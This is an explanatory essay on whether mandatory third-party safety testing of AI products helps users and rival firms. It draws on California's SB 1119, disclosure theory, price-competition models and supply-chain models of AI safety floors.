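# Does mandatory third-party safety testing of AI products benefit users and rival firms?

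## What mandatory outside testing is and whom it can affect

Mandatory third-party safety testing legally requires a product's maker to let an independent body check the product or how the maker keeps it safe. Such requirements are common outside AI. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) describes eight programmes in which US federal agencies rely on private checkers, for products including imported food, children's products, medical devices and telecommunications equipment. AI developers have mostly chosen their own outside checkers or gone without, but that has begun to change. On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, a law on chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* describes it as the first US law to require independent child-safety audits.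 Illinois legislators have also considered outside checks on AI firms, in SB 315.

Mandatory outside testing costs money. Whether the benefits to users or rival firms exceed that cost depends a good deal on what kind of test the law requires.

### Tests, audits and certificates

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, Bogen (2025) found that people who work on AI often treat "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" as the same thing. Product-safety specialists define their terms more strictly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. It defines an audit as gathering information about an object and judging how far it meets requirements specified beforehand, and certification as a third party's statement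 that the object meets them.

Slightly narrower definitions are more useful for AI. A third-party test is a measurement of a product's behaviour by a body that neither makes nor buys the product. An audit is an outside check of whether a firm follows stated rules or its own safety framework, and it may not involve testing the product. A certification is a published pass, grade or licence based on a test or an audit.

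To test a homework chatbot that a company sells to schools, a tester would pose as a pupil and talk to it. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes a similar test of 11 apps. One AI system played a child of 10 to 17 in 1,144 conversations, and a second graded them. It failed 47% of the conversations, though the apps built for schools did better than the companion and assistant apps. A test like this shows how the product behaves at the time of testing, towards the kind of child the tester imagined. KORA's testers concede that an artificial child may not talk like a real one, and that short conversations miss effects that build up over weeks. The conversations also can't show what the company does with a pupil's messages afterwards.

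An auditor would ask for the company's records instead. SB 1119 is an example, and it could apply to a school chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, read it as covering any chatbot that can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs, whatever its makers designed it for, although colleges offering a chatbot solely for education are exempt. The law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls and to describe its policies, its safeguards and the documentation of any testing of those safeguards. It does not require the auditor to exchange any messages with the chatbot. An auditor could therefore confirm that the company has a crisis protocol, a senior person in charge of it and a file of test results without learning that the chatbot answers a despairing twelve-year-old badly.

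KORA also checked sign-up pages, settings, parental controls and privacy policies. These looked middling but not alarming, and the worse problems appeared once the simulated child began to talk. Checking records and settings can expose other faults. An audit announced by the London School of Economics (LSE) combined product walkthroughs with data tracking and found that none of the generative AI education tools it examined complied with UK data protection rules. A tester who only chatted with the tools would probably have missed most of these faults.

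Some proposals combine the two kinds of check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims and evaluate the developers' systems and practices. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which outside testers of public products could not reach.

A certificate spares the school's purchasing officer from reading any of this, but a bare pass does not distinguish a product that barely passed from one that did very well. A grade from A to E, such as KORA awards, keeps some of that difference. A certificate can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the software. And a certificate can be no more reliable than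 the tests it is based on, which in AI are often weak. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

Independence varies as well. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant the maker hires and controls does not count as a third party. Bogen suggests asking who decides which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are published.

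### Compulsion and publicity

"Mandatory" can describe the safety standard, the outside check, or both. In four of the eight programmes that McAllister studied, private checkers assess standards that every seller must meet. In the other four, they assess standards that sellers adopt by choice, such as the rules for the organic food label. In six of the eight, a firm that wants to show compliance must hire an outside checker. A seller may therefore be free to go without a label but need an outside check to use it.

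Under a voluntary system, developers decide whether to have their products tested. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says voluntary outside testing can provide expertise or staff that a developer lacks. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, participation was concentrated among a few developers, and the outside evaluators depended on those companies' goodwill for access. Some outsiders can run tests without permission. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, ran more than 2,600 test interactions with Google's AI search features, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (2026). A mandate can bring in firms that would rather stay out and give outsiders access to records they could not otherwise obtain.

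Lawmakers must also choose who sees the result. SB 1119 requires each covered company to send a summary of its audit to California's Attorney General and post a high-level summary on its website. The full report stays confidential, though the Attorney General may demand it for cause. One argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of how to defeat a chatbot's safeguards would help people who want to defeat them. But secrecy also limits who can act on the result. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that US agencies once aimed inspection results mainly at officials who could fine or close a business, but have increasingly aimed them at consumers, who can switch to a competitor. A result that only a regulator sees can still lead to a fix or a fine, but it can't help a school choose between two chatbots.

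### The parties and how value reaches them

Users are the people who talk to the product. They often do not buy it themselves, as when a school buys a chatbot for its pupils. Bystanders neither buy nor use the product, but it can still harm them, for instance when someone uses a chatbot to defraud them.

Testing can affect the tested developer, its rivals, and downstream firms, which build products on another company's model. The tested developer may be a frontier developer, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models. Several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training computation, while Brundage and colleagues set it at performance within a year of the best available. Large rivals can usually afford the same checks, but small rivals and would-be entrants may not be able to. Downstream firms, such as the seller of a school chatbot, take on the faults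 of the model they use. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found that every app inherits the baseline safety of its underlying model.

A mandate also affects testers, because it creates customers for them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and suggests this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. Many testing organisations are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they risk depending financially on the companies they assess.

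The most direct benefit of outside testing is that developers can repair the faults it finds before they harm users or bystanders. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed.

Buyers can also benefit by choosing better, even if no product improves. If results are public and comparable, a school can switch to the chatbot that suits its pupils, which gives sellers a reason to compete on safety. Developers may raise prices to recover the cost of testing and fixes, though trusted results could also lower prices by making buyers less reliant on well-known brands.

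News about one firm can change demand for another firm's product, which economists call a reputation spillover. Brundage and colleagues note that after the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, distrust spread across companies and lasted for years. The toy recalls of 2007 were a similar case. If testing prevents such a scandal, it protects firms that did nothing wrong.

A careful developer may instead profit from a competitor's public failure through business stealing, in which one firm gains the sales that a rival loses. Good test results can matter most to a company without a strong brand. Dranove and Jin cite the conventional view that favourable reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the American market in the 1970s.

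Developers may learn from each other's failures, since an auditor who works for several companies can recognise a recurring fault and share the fix if confidentiality terms allow it. A mandate can also protect careful firms from being undercut by rivals that make the same safety claims but save money by skipping voluntary checks. Requiring everyone to pay shrinks that cost advantage.

The last channel is fixed cost, which does not grow with sales. Suppose an audit costs $200,000. A developer serving 4 million pupils pays 5 cents a pupil, while one serving 100,000 pays $2. A large firm can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, because the rule burdens its smaller competitors more. Using a rule this way is known as raising rivals' costs. SB 1119 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audit until 2032. This saves smaller firms the expense, but it also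 means their chatbots can go unaudited while children use them.

### Consumer surplus, profit and pass-through

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid for a product, minus what they paid. Profit is what the seller takes in, minus its costs. Pass-through is the share of a cost or saving that reaches buyers through the price.

Suppose three schools, each with 1,000 pupils, would pay at most $16, $13 and $12 a pupil for a chatbot. The developer spends $6 a pupil to run it and charges $10. An outside test exposes a fault, and the developer adds a safeguard that costs $2 a pupil. The developer raises the price by $1, so pass-through is 50%.

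| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price per pupil | $10 | $11 |
| Running cost per pupil | $6 | $8 |
| Consumer surplus, three schools | $11,000 | $8,000 |
| Developer's profit | $12,000 | $9,000 |

The schools and the developer each bear half of the safeguard's $6,000 cost. The example doesn't yet account for the safeguard's value. If it makes the chatbot worth $4 more per pupil to every school, consumer surplus at the new price becomes $20,000, well above its original level, but the developer is still $3,000 worse off. If the developer raised the price to $13, it would make a profit of $15,000 and the schools would have a surplus of $14,000, leaving both better off than before the test.

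Unlike the safeguard, a flat fee paid to the tester does not change what it costs to serve one more pupil, so in the simplest case the most profitable price stays the same and the seller pays the fee out of profit. Buyers may pay higher prices later if the fee drives some sellers out and the rest face less competition.

Buyers' mistakes also distort surplus figures. A school that believes a chatbot is safer than it is will pay too much for it. When a test corrects that belief, the school's willingness to pay falls, and a careless analyst would count this as a loss even though the school has avoided a bad purchase.

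The table does not include bystanders. Suppose the safeguard also prevents $10,000 a year in harm by stopping pupils from using the chatbot to torment children elsewhere. Those children neither buy nor sell the chatbot, so the benefit to them is not counted in consumer surplus or profit. It is not part of pass-through because it does not reach them through a price. Even if the schools placed no value on the safeguard, and they and the developer together lost $6,000, society would be $4,000 better off. Economists call such harms externalities. They enter the developer's accounts only if something puts them there, such as a court award of damages. A harm that a pupil suffers and the school never notices can similarly be left out of the calculation.

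### What "rivals benefit" can mean

The claim that testing benefits rival firms can mean that each rival gains, that the average rival gains, or that the industry's total profit rises. One of these can be true while the others are false. Imagine that a new testing law exposes a serious fault at one developer, which loses $5 million in profit. A large competitor with a clean result gains $6 million, a mid-sized one gains $1 million, and a small one loses $4 million because of the cost of its own audit. The average rival gains $1 million, but the small rival is worse off, and the industry's total profit, counting the developer that failed, falls by $2 million. These figures leave out any entrant that gives up before launch because it cannot afford the audit.

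## Economic theory of forced disclosure

Economic theory gives a reason to think that developers would publish test results even without a mandate, although legislators who impose one presumably expect some to keep quiet otherwise. A seller who can prove for free that its product is good should want to do so, and buyers should think worse of sellers who offer no proof. Economists call this argument unraveling, because silent sellers disclose one by one, starting with the best. Dranove and Jin trace the word to a 1978 example by Kip Viscusi about labour markets. Later theorists have mostly studied why unraveling fails, and the cause of the failure largely determines who gains from a mandate.

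### Why good sellers should volunteer

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing or give a vague answer but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A seller who promises nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, and the seller does best by disclosing the exact number. Grossman's seller has no competitors, so the result does not depend on competition.

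The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose five developers each sell one chatbot licence, and the chatbots are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to any school. Schools know these values but not which chatbot is which. If nobody offers proof, a school will pay the average, $60. The developer of the $100 chatbot would therefore rather have it tested and charge $100. The four untested chatbots are then worth $50 on average, so the developer of the $80 chatbot wants a test as well, followed by the developers of the $60 and $40 chatbots.

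| Best chatbot still untested | What a school pays for an untested chatbot | Developer's gain from a free test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $60 | $40 |
| $80 | $50 | $30 |
| $60 | $40 | $20 |
| $40 | $30 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $0 |

Only the developer of the $20 chatbot has no reason to seek a test, and schools can work out what it is worth once the other developers have had theirs tested. Paul Milgrom published a game-theoretic version of the argument in 1981. In markets where Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds, a law against lying is enough, and a disclosure mandate only adds cost.

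Grossman also considers products whose quality is too expensive to describe or check. A seller can instead guarantee an outcome, as a lawyer does by charging much less if the client loses. A chatbot developer could similarly promise to compensate schools for particular failures, without any outsider having to measure anything. But a guarantee only works if both sides can later observe whether the specified event happened. Dranove and Jin note that warranties are rare for professional services, whose buyers often cannot judge quality even afterward. A school may have the same difficulty judging a chatbot's effect on a pupil's state of mind.

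### Costly tests and trusting buyers

Unraveling depends on strong assumptions. Dranove and Jin list eight, including that quality has a single dimension, that sellers know their own quality and can prove it for free, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller stays silent.

If a test costs $15 in the example above, the developers of the three best chatbots still pay for one. The developer of the $40 chatbot would gain only $10 from a test, so the last two stay silent and each receives $30. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when proof is costly, generally only sellers above some cut-off offer it. He also found that a mandate is wasteful when cost is the only reason for silence. Here it would make the last two developers spend $30 between them. One would then charge $40 and the other $20, so schools would pay the same total as before. The tests would move $10 from the worse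 developer to the better one without creating any value.

A disclosure rule can also discourage sellers from learning about their own products. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. Mandatory third-party testing partly avoids this problem because a developer cannot choose to remain ignorant of what someone else measures, though the developer could still run fewer tests of its own.

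The case for a mandate is stronger when buyers don't take a missing rating as a sign of low quality. They may not know that ratings exist, may not understand them, or may assume that an unrated product is about average. Patients may stubbornly believe that their own hospital is better than most. Suppose every school keeps valuing an untested chatbot at $60, whatever the other developers do. The developers of the $60, $40 and $20 chatbots would gain nothing from even a free test, and two schools would overpay by $20 and $40. A mandate would end the overpayment at the expense of the two worst developers. It would not raise sales or prices for the best two, who would already have proved their quality.

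Staying silent can also protect a whole industry. Milgrom and John Roberts pointed out in 1986 that disclosure can lower buyers' opinion of every product on sale. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A developer with an unusually safe chatbot could have the same reason to withhold its test results if publishing them would alert schools to a danger they had never considered. A firm may also withhold a good result because publishing it would lead people to expect further results later, when the product may do worse.

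### Why a good firm may fear a good rival

Unlike the factors above, price competition can explain why a firm with an excellent product would turn down a free test that buyers understand. In the model in *Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009), two firms know each other's quality, buyers know neither's, and the better firm proves its quality. The rival then faces two dangers, as Hotz and Xiao (2006) explain in *Strategic Information Disclosure*. If buyers think its product is poor, many will buy nothing. If they think it is as good as the leader's, they will choose on price alone, and the firms will undercut each other until neither makes a profit. The rival earns most when buyers think its product is decent but clearly worse than the leader's.

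*Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (Janssen and Roy, 2011) describes how a low-quality rival in Board's model can stay silent to pass for average. A rival as good as the leader can also profit from passing for average, because it avoids a price war. Buyers who see no test result therefore can't conclude that the product is bad, and unraveling stops. This result requires buyers to differ enough in how much they care about quality, since otherwise a second-best product would have no separate group of buyers.

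Board concludes that a mandate can promote competition and raise consumer surplus at the expense of profits, and may also make the market more efficient. Here, sellers withhold information because they compete, although people usually expect competition to encourage disclosure. *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* likewise finds that two competing firms reveal less than a monopolist would, and Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) find more disclosure under a cartel than under a duopoly.

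In Hotz and Xiao's model, firms differ in location as well as product quality. One firm is in the inner city and the other in an upscale suburb, and buyers live along the line between them. Some buyers want only adequate quality, while others will pay for every improvement. When the demanding buyers are concentrated near the suburb, the two firms attract different kinds of customers. If the suburban firm proves that its product is good, the inner-city firm may then stay silent even though its own product is just as good, and buyers continue to think it average. Proof would make the products closer substitutes, and both firms would have to cut prices to keep their customers. The inner-city firm offers proof only when its own product is good and the suburban one is bad.

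Distance in this model can represent any difference in taste, such as whether a school prefers a chatty tutor or a terse one. Hotz and Xiao assume that the firms know each other's quality, partly because companies can hire experts to test competing products. Chatbot developers can test a rival's chatbot by using it.

The same firms in this market could disclose their quality or stay silent, depending on what buyers believe. Hotz and Xiao acknowledge that if buyers assume the worst about any untested product, the inner-city firm in their example must prove its quality or lose those buyers. A mandate would remove the uncertainty about whether firms disclose.

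Janssen and Roy reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which neither firm knows the other's quality and buyers treat a high price as a sign of a good product. A firm that doesn't disclose its quality hesitates to cut its price, because buyers might take the cut as a sign of poor quality. This keeps prices high for both firms. Under some conditions neither firm discloses even when disclosure costs almost nothing, and a mandate can reduce the profits of both good and bad firms. Buyers might learn nothing new from the published results because they had already inferred quality from prices, but they would pay less.

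These models may help explain why some firms withhold information about quality or oppose disclosure rules. Janssen and Roy cite evidence that about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, did not disclose their quality through the National Committee on Quality Assurance. Hotz and Xiao point to lobbying by trade associations. Car dealers helped to end federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars in 1976, and hospitals opposed compulsory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. This behaviour fits the theory that disclosure reduces profits across an industry, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as the cost of compliance or a wish to hide bad results.

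Competition does not always discourage disclosure. Janssen and Teteryatnikova find that it restores unraveling when products differ in matters of taste rather than quality. Theory therefore shows that firms with good products can have a reason to stay silent, but not how often they do.

### Two markets compared

The following hypothetical example shows how a mandate can help buyers in one market and sellers in another. Two developers, Ash and Birch, know each other's quality and compete on price. Production and testing cost nothing. A buyer with taste *t* gains *tq − p* from a chatbot of quality *q* at price *p*, and tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each buyer buys at most one chatbot, and buys neither if both would leave them worse off. Buyers learn about quality only from test results. The number of buyers is set at 1.

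Suppose buyers believe that Ash's quality is 1 and Birch's is 0.5. Let Ash charge *P* and Birch charge *p*. A buyer is indifferent between the two when *t − P = 0.5t − p*, or *t = 2(P − p)*, and indifferent between Birch and nothing when *t = 2p*. Buyers above the upper cut-off choose Ash, and those between the cut-offs choose Birch:

- Ash sells 1 − 2(*P − p*), and its most profitable price is *P* = (1 + 2*p*)/4.
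- Birch sells 2*P* − 4*p*, and its most profitable price is *p* = *P*/4.

Solving the two price equations together gives *P* = 2/7 and *p* = 1/14. Ash serves 4/7 of buyers and earns 8/49. Birch serves 2/7 and earns 1/49. The remaining 1/7 buy nothing.

**In Case A, the products are equally good.** Both chatbots have quality 1, but Birch has stayed silent and buyers believe its quality is 0.5. At the prices just calculated, profits total 9/49. Birch's customers get a better product than they expected, so true consumer surplus is 15/49. When a mandate reveals that the products are equal, the price falls to zero, which eliminates profits and raises consumer surplus to 1/2. Nearly all of the buyers' gain comes from the developers' lost profits. The rest comes from the 1/7 of buyers who previously bought neither chatbot and now get one.

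Buyers can reasonably believe that Birch's quality is 0.5. Suppose a silent developer's chatbot is equally likely to be excellent, with quality 1, or worthless, with quality 0. Either kind of developer earns 1/49 by staying silent beside Ash and nothing by being tested, so both stay silent and the buyers' estimate is right on average. A mandate would sometimes reveal a worthless product, leaving Ash a monopolist that charges 1/2. Averaged over both possibilities, consumer surplus still rises, from 13/49 to 5/16, and combined profits fall from 9/49 to 1/8. Total surplus falls slightly, because half the buyers don't buy at the monopoly price.

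**Case B: one product is better.** Ash's true quality is 1 and Birch's is 0.5, but buyers cannot tell which is which. They expect 0.75 from either, so they choose on price alone and the price falls to zero. Profits are zero and consumer surplus is 3/8. A mandate reveals the difference, which lets Ash charge 2/7 and Birch charge 1/14. Combined profits rise to 9/49 and consumer surplus falls to 13/49. Total surplus still rises because more of the buyers who care most about quality get the better product.

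| | Profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Case A, before the mandate | 9/49 (0.18) | 15/49 (0.31) | 24/49 (0.49) |
| Case A, after the mandate | 0 | 1/2 (0.50) | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Case B, before the mandate | 0 | 3/8 (0.38) | 3/8 (0.38) |
| Case B, after the mandate | 9/49 (0.18) | 13/49 (0.27) | 22/49 (0.45) |

Even Birch gains in Case B, although the test shows its product is worse. It goes from earning nothing in a price war to earning 1/49 from buyers who want something cheaper than Ash's chatbot. In *The value of public information in vertically differentiated markets*, Canidio and Gall find more generally that information produced by one firm also benefits its competitor. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit, so Canidio and Gall expect firms to produce more information when they coordinate, for instance through an industry association.

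In Case B, Ash would gain 8/49 by proving its quality, so it should do so voluntarily if a test were free and buyers trusted it. A mandate therefore helps the developers only if something prevents Ash from doing this, such as the lack of a trusted tester or a common scale. If the obstacle were a testing cost above 8/49, forcing both developers to pay it would leave them worse off as a pair.

In *Designing Vertical Differentiation with Information*, Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of Case B. In their model, firms are as uncertain as buyers about whose product is better, an assumption they consider realistic for new or hard-to-test products. If every buyer must choose one of the two products, industry profits are highest when a third party reveals the true ranking. Consumer surplus is highest when the published information never overturns the ranking that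 buyers already believe. This conflict between industry profits and consumer surplus remains when buyers can also choose neither product, although some information then helps them decide whether to buy.

Leaving aside any safety improvement, testing tends to favour buyers when it shows that products are similar and sellers when it shows that they differ. The effect also depends on how the results are reported. If every serious developer earns the same pass, a certificate may convince schools that the chatbots are interchangeable and push prices down. Grading the same chatbots from A to E could reveal differences between them and let all their developers charge more.

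### Investment in safety and harm to bystanders

These models take quality as fixed, but a main reason for testing AI products is to make them safer. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures (2021)* distinguishes disclosure that helps consumers choose among existing products from disclosure that encourages sellers to improve them. The second effect could reverse the result in Case B. Before the mandate, Ash earns nothing from having the better chatbot, so it has little reason to keep spending on quality. If Ash's quality fell to 0.5, consumer surplus would be 1/4, slightly less than the 13/49 with the mandate. Canidio and Gall similarly find that public information may prevent quality from degrading when firms choose it themselves.

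Published scores give developers only a limited incentive to improve, however. With Ash's quality at 1, Birch's profit is highest when its own quality is 4/7, or about 0.57. Birch would not go further even if improvements were free, because getting closer to Ash would intensify price competition. Consumer surplus would not return to 3/8 until Birch's quality reached about 0.77, a level that a minimum safety standard could require. Developers may also neglect whatever the test does not measure, and a noisy test weakens the reward for any improvement.

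The calculations also leave out harm to bystanders. Janssen and Roy's definition of quality includes safety and environmental damage, but only the kind "that buyers care about". A mandate can therefore help bystanders while hurting buyers. Suppose that in Case B only Birch's chatbot, the weaker one, harms bystanders, for example by helping its users to harass them. The mandate cuts Birch's share of buyers from 1/2 to 2/7, so this harm falls by 43% even though consumer surplus also falls. In Case A, the mandate makes the chatbots free and everyone uses one. If each user of either chatbot causes the same small harm to bystanders, total harm rises by a sixth.

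## Models of safety rules in the AI supply chain

Ash and Birch each made a whole chatbot, but a downstream firm can build one on another firm's model. Both firms can then spend money on making the chatbot safer, and a rule that binds one firm can change what the other does.

Recent economic models examine this problem and that of a developer whose product may harm people who never bought it. In these models, a product that tests below a minimum safety level, called a floor, can be barred from sale or withdrawn on a regulator's order. A law that only required scores to be published would work mainly by informing buyers, as in Board's model of price competition.

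### How a weak floor can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a model maker and a downstream firm that adapts the model for a particular use. The order of moves is:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for one firm, both or neither.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The model maker brings the model to some level of safety.
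4. The downstream firm adds to that level.
5. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, which the model maker and the downstream firm split equally. Let *g* be the safety level the model maker reaches and *d* the final level. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so the model maker earns *d − g²* and the downstream firm earns *d − (d − g)²*.

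With no rule, the downstream firm adds 0.5 units of safety however safe the model already is, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than the 1 it receives. The model maker faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.5, so final safety is 1 and each firm earns 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below its current level of 1. The model maker can then invest nothing, knowing that the downstream firm must reach 0.9 alone or leave the market. The downstream firm spends 0.81 to do so and keeps 0.09. The model maker earns 0.90 without spending anything, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

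| Floor | Model maker's safety | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream, 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Downstream, 1.3 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| Upstream, 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Upstream, 0.6, and downstream, 1.3 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In this example, any downstream safety floor between 0.75 and 1 lowers safety. A floor between 1 and 4 raises it, but the model maker then does only enough to keep the downstream firm from leaving. A floor above 4 would make the product unprofitable for at least one firm, so nobody would supply it.

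Floors of 0.6 for the model maker and 1.3 for the downstream firm raise safety and leave both firms better off than having no rule. Each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue, so both do too little. Together they would earn the most if each added 1, for a profit of 1 each. A promise to do this would not hold, because once the model maker had invested 1, the downstream firm could add only 0.5 and earn 1.25, leaving the model maker with 0.5. Legal floors make such a promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that some pair of slightly higher floors benefits both firms whenever each receives part of the revenue, and suggest this may help explain why some firms call for regulation.

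The example uses a fixed revenue split, but in the paper the firms bargain over the split once they know the floors. Bargaining does not necessarily prevent the harm. If the firms chose the split that maximised their combined profit under the 0.9 floor, the model maker would receive about 89% of the revenue and contribute 0.45, and final safety would still be 0.9. Laufer and colleagues report that floors can also backfire in simulations with other common bargaining rules. They prove that for any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, some weak downstream floor backfires. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the downstream firm gets a larger share.

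An extended version of the model covers products that differ in performance as well as safety. In one example with three downstream firms, a safety floor on those firms alone made two of the three products less safe. In simulations of nearly 50,000 games with one downstream firm, the floor backfired when it was just below the safety level that the firms would have reached without a rule.

A regulator may have trouble avoiding that range because it cannot observe what firms would have done without the rule. However, the theorem shows only that harmful floors exist, not that real floors are likely to be harmful. It also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. The downstream firm has no competitors in the basic model, and the profits in the table leave out harm to users and bystanders.

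### Competition between downstream firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one model maker whose customers compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use the same model for their chatbots. The model maker first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add their own safety training, then choose how much to sell.

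If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may pay a fine or lose its good reputation. The model maker doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge agencies more for a safer model because that model is worth more to them.

Competition leads the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this business stealing, but the industry as a whole does not.

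In Tsoy's formulas, a cost saving is worth (2 + *s*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *s*) times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry, where *m* is the number of firms and *s* is the similarity of their products, from 0 to 1. If *s* is 0.5, this factor is 1.33 with two firms and 2.33 with five. If doubling safety training also halves accident costs, the firms' products end up with 15% more safety training than would maximise industry profit when there are two firms, and 53% more when there are five.

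Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds consumer surplus to profits but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so overinvestment by this measure does not mean that the products are too safe for users. Even by this measure, a market with two firms never has overinvestment, and when *s* is 0.5, overinvestment begins only at eight firms.

The model maker may invest too little in safety training because every downstream firm benefits from it and bargains to keep part of the gain. The following example uses Tsoy's formulas to show how a rule for the model maker can help.

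Suppose there are four downstream firms. A firm whose product has *x* units of safety training loses 100/*x* in profit to accidents. A unit of its own training costs 1, so it wants 10 units in total. The model maker's training costs 0.25 a unit but is less relevant to each firm's business, so *n* units of it replace only √*n* units of a firm's own. Each firm bargains with the model maker, and the two split the benefit of the model equally.

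Without a rule, the model maker does 16 units of training, which are worth 4 units to each firm. Each firm adds the remaining 6. Further training by the model maker would save the firms more than it cost, but the model maker would receive only half of the saving.

Tsoy describes a minimum level of safety training for the model maker as an upstream audit. This minimum is more like a test with a pass mark than a check of the firm's procedures, because it sets a required level of safety. The table shows what happens as the minimum rises.

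| Model maker's training | Each firm's own training | Total in each product | Change in model maker's profit | Change in each firm's profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 (no rule) | 6 | 10 | – | – |
| 36 | 4 | 10 | −1 | +1 |
| 64 | 2 | 10 | −4 | +2 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | −9 | +3 |

None of these minimums makes the finished products safer, because the downstream firms cut their own training to match. The rule saves money because the model maker does once the training that four firms would otherwise do separately. With a minimum of 64 units, combined profit rises by 4, though the model maker loses 4.

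Once the minimum exceeds 100, the downstream firms have no training left to cut, and the products become safer. At 144 units, each product has the equivalent of 12 units, but the model maker's profit is about 16.7 lower than without the rule. If the model maker earned less than that without the rule, it will leave the market, and the downstream firms will lose the model. A strict downstream minimum can have a similar effect, because those firms may choose not to use the model.

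In Tsoy's model, a downstream floor below 10 changes nothing, and a higher one never leads the model maker to do less. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak downstream floor can backfire, a difference Tsoy attributes to their quadratic costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining.

The formulas suggest a more specific explanation. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the downstream firm normally adds the same amount of safety however much the model maker has provided. A safety floor forces it to make up any shortfall, so the model maker can save money by investing less. Tsoy's downstream firms aim for a fixed total level of safety, so they would make up the shortfall even without a floor. Tsoy's model maker also has a reason to keep investing, because its fees reflect the work it saves its customers, whereas Laufer and colleagues' model maker receives the same share of revenue however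 little it contributes.

Tsoy's account seems more plausible when downstream firms can judge a model's safety and negotiate a price that reflects it. A small company that pays a published price for each use of a model is less able to reward the model maker for safety.

Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces rules perfectly, with audits that have a fixed cost and do not distort firms' safety investments. Tsoy also assumes a single model maker and identical downstream firms. The analysis covers lesser errors that become less common with more safety training but leaves out catastrophic risk, so it can't be used to determine how much a developer should spend to prevent a rare disaster.

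### Testing when nobody knows the harm

To set a useful safety floor, a regulator needs some idea of how much harm a product will cause. With a new AI system, both the regulator and the developer may be unsure. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem in a model with one developer, a population of households and a regulator.

The developer starts with a finished product and a private opinion about its risks, which is often more optimistic than society's. The regulator either allows full release or limits the product to a trial group. The developer sets a price and releases the product within that limit. Everyone then sees the trial results, and the regulator approves wider release or orders the product withdrawn. The paper calls the trial a beta test, although the trial measures harm to society and companies usually run beta tests to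 find out how well a product works.

Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $20 a year for a chatbot. There is a 30% chance that each user would cause $100 a year of harm to others, and a 70% chance that users would cause none. The expected harm is $30 per user, so releasing the chatbot to everyone would cost society an expected $10 per user.

If a year's trial with 20 people would show whether the chatbot is harmful, the trial's expected cost is $200. There is a 70% chance that the chatbot is harmless, in which case releasing it to everyone the following year is worth $20,000. The trial therefore gives society an expected benefit of $14,000. But a developer that does not pay for harm to others has no reason to wait for the result.

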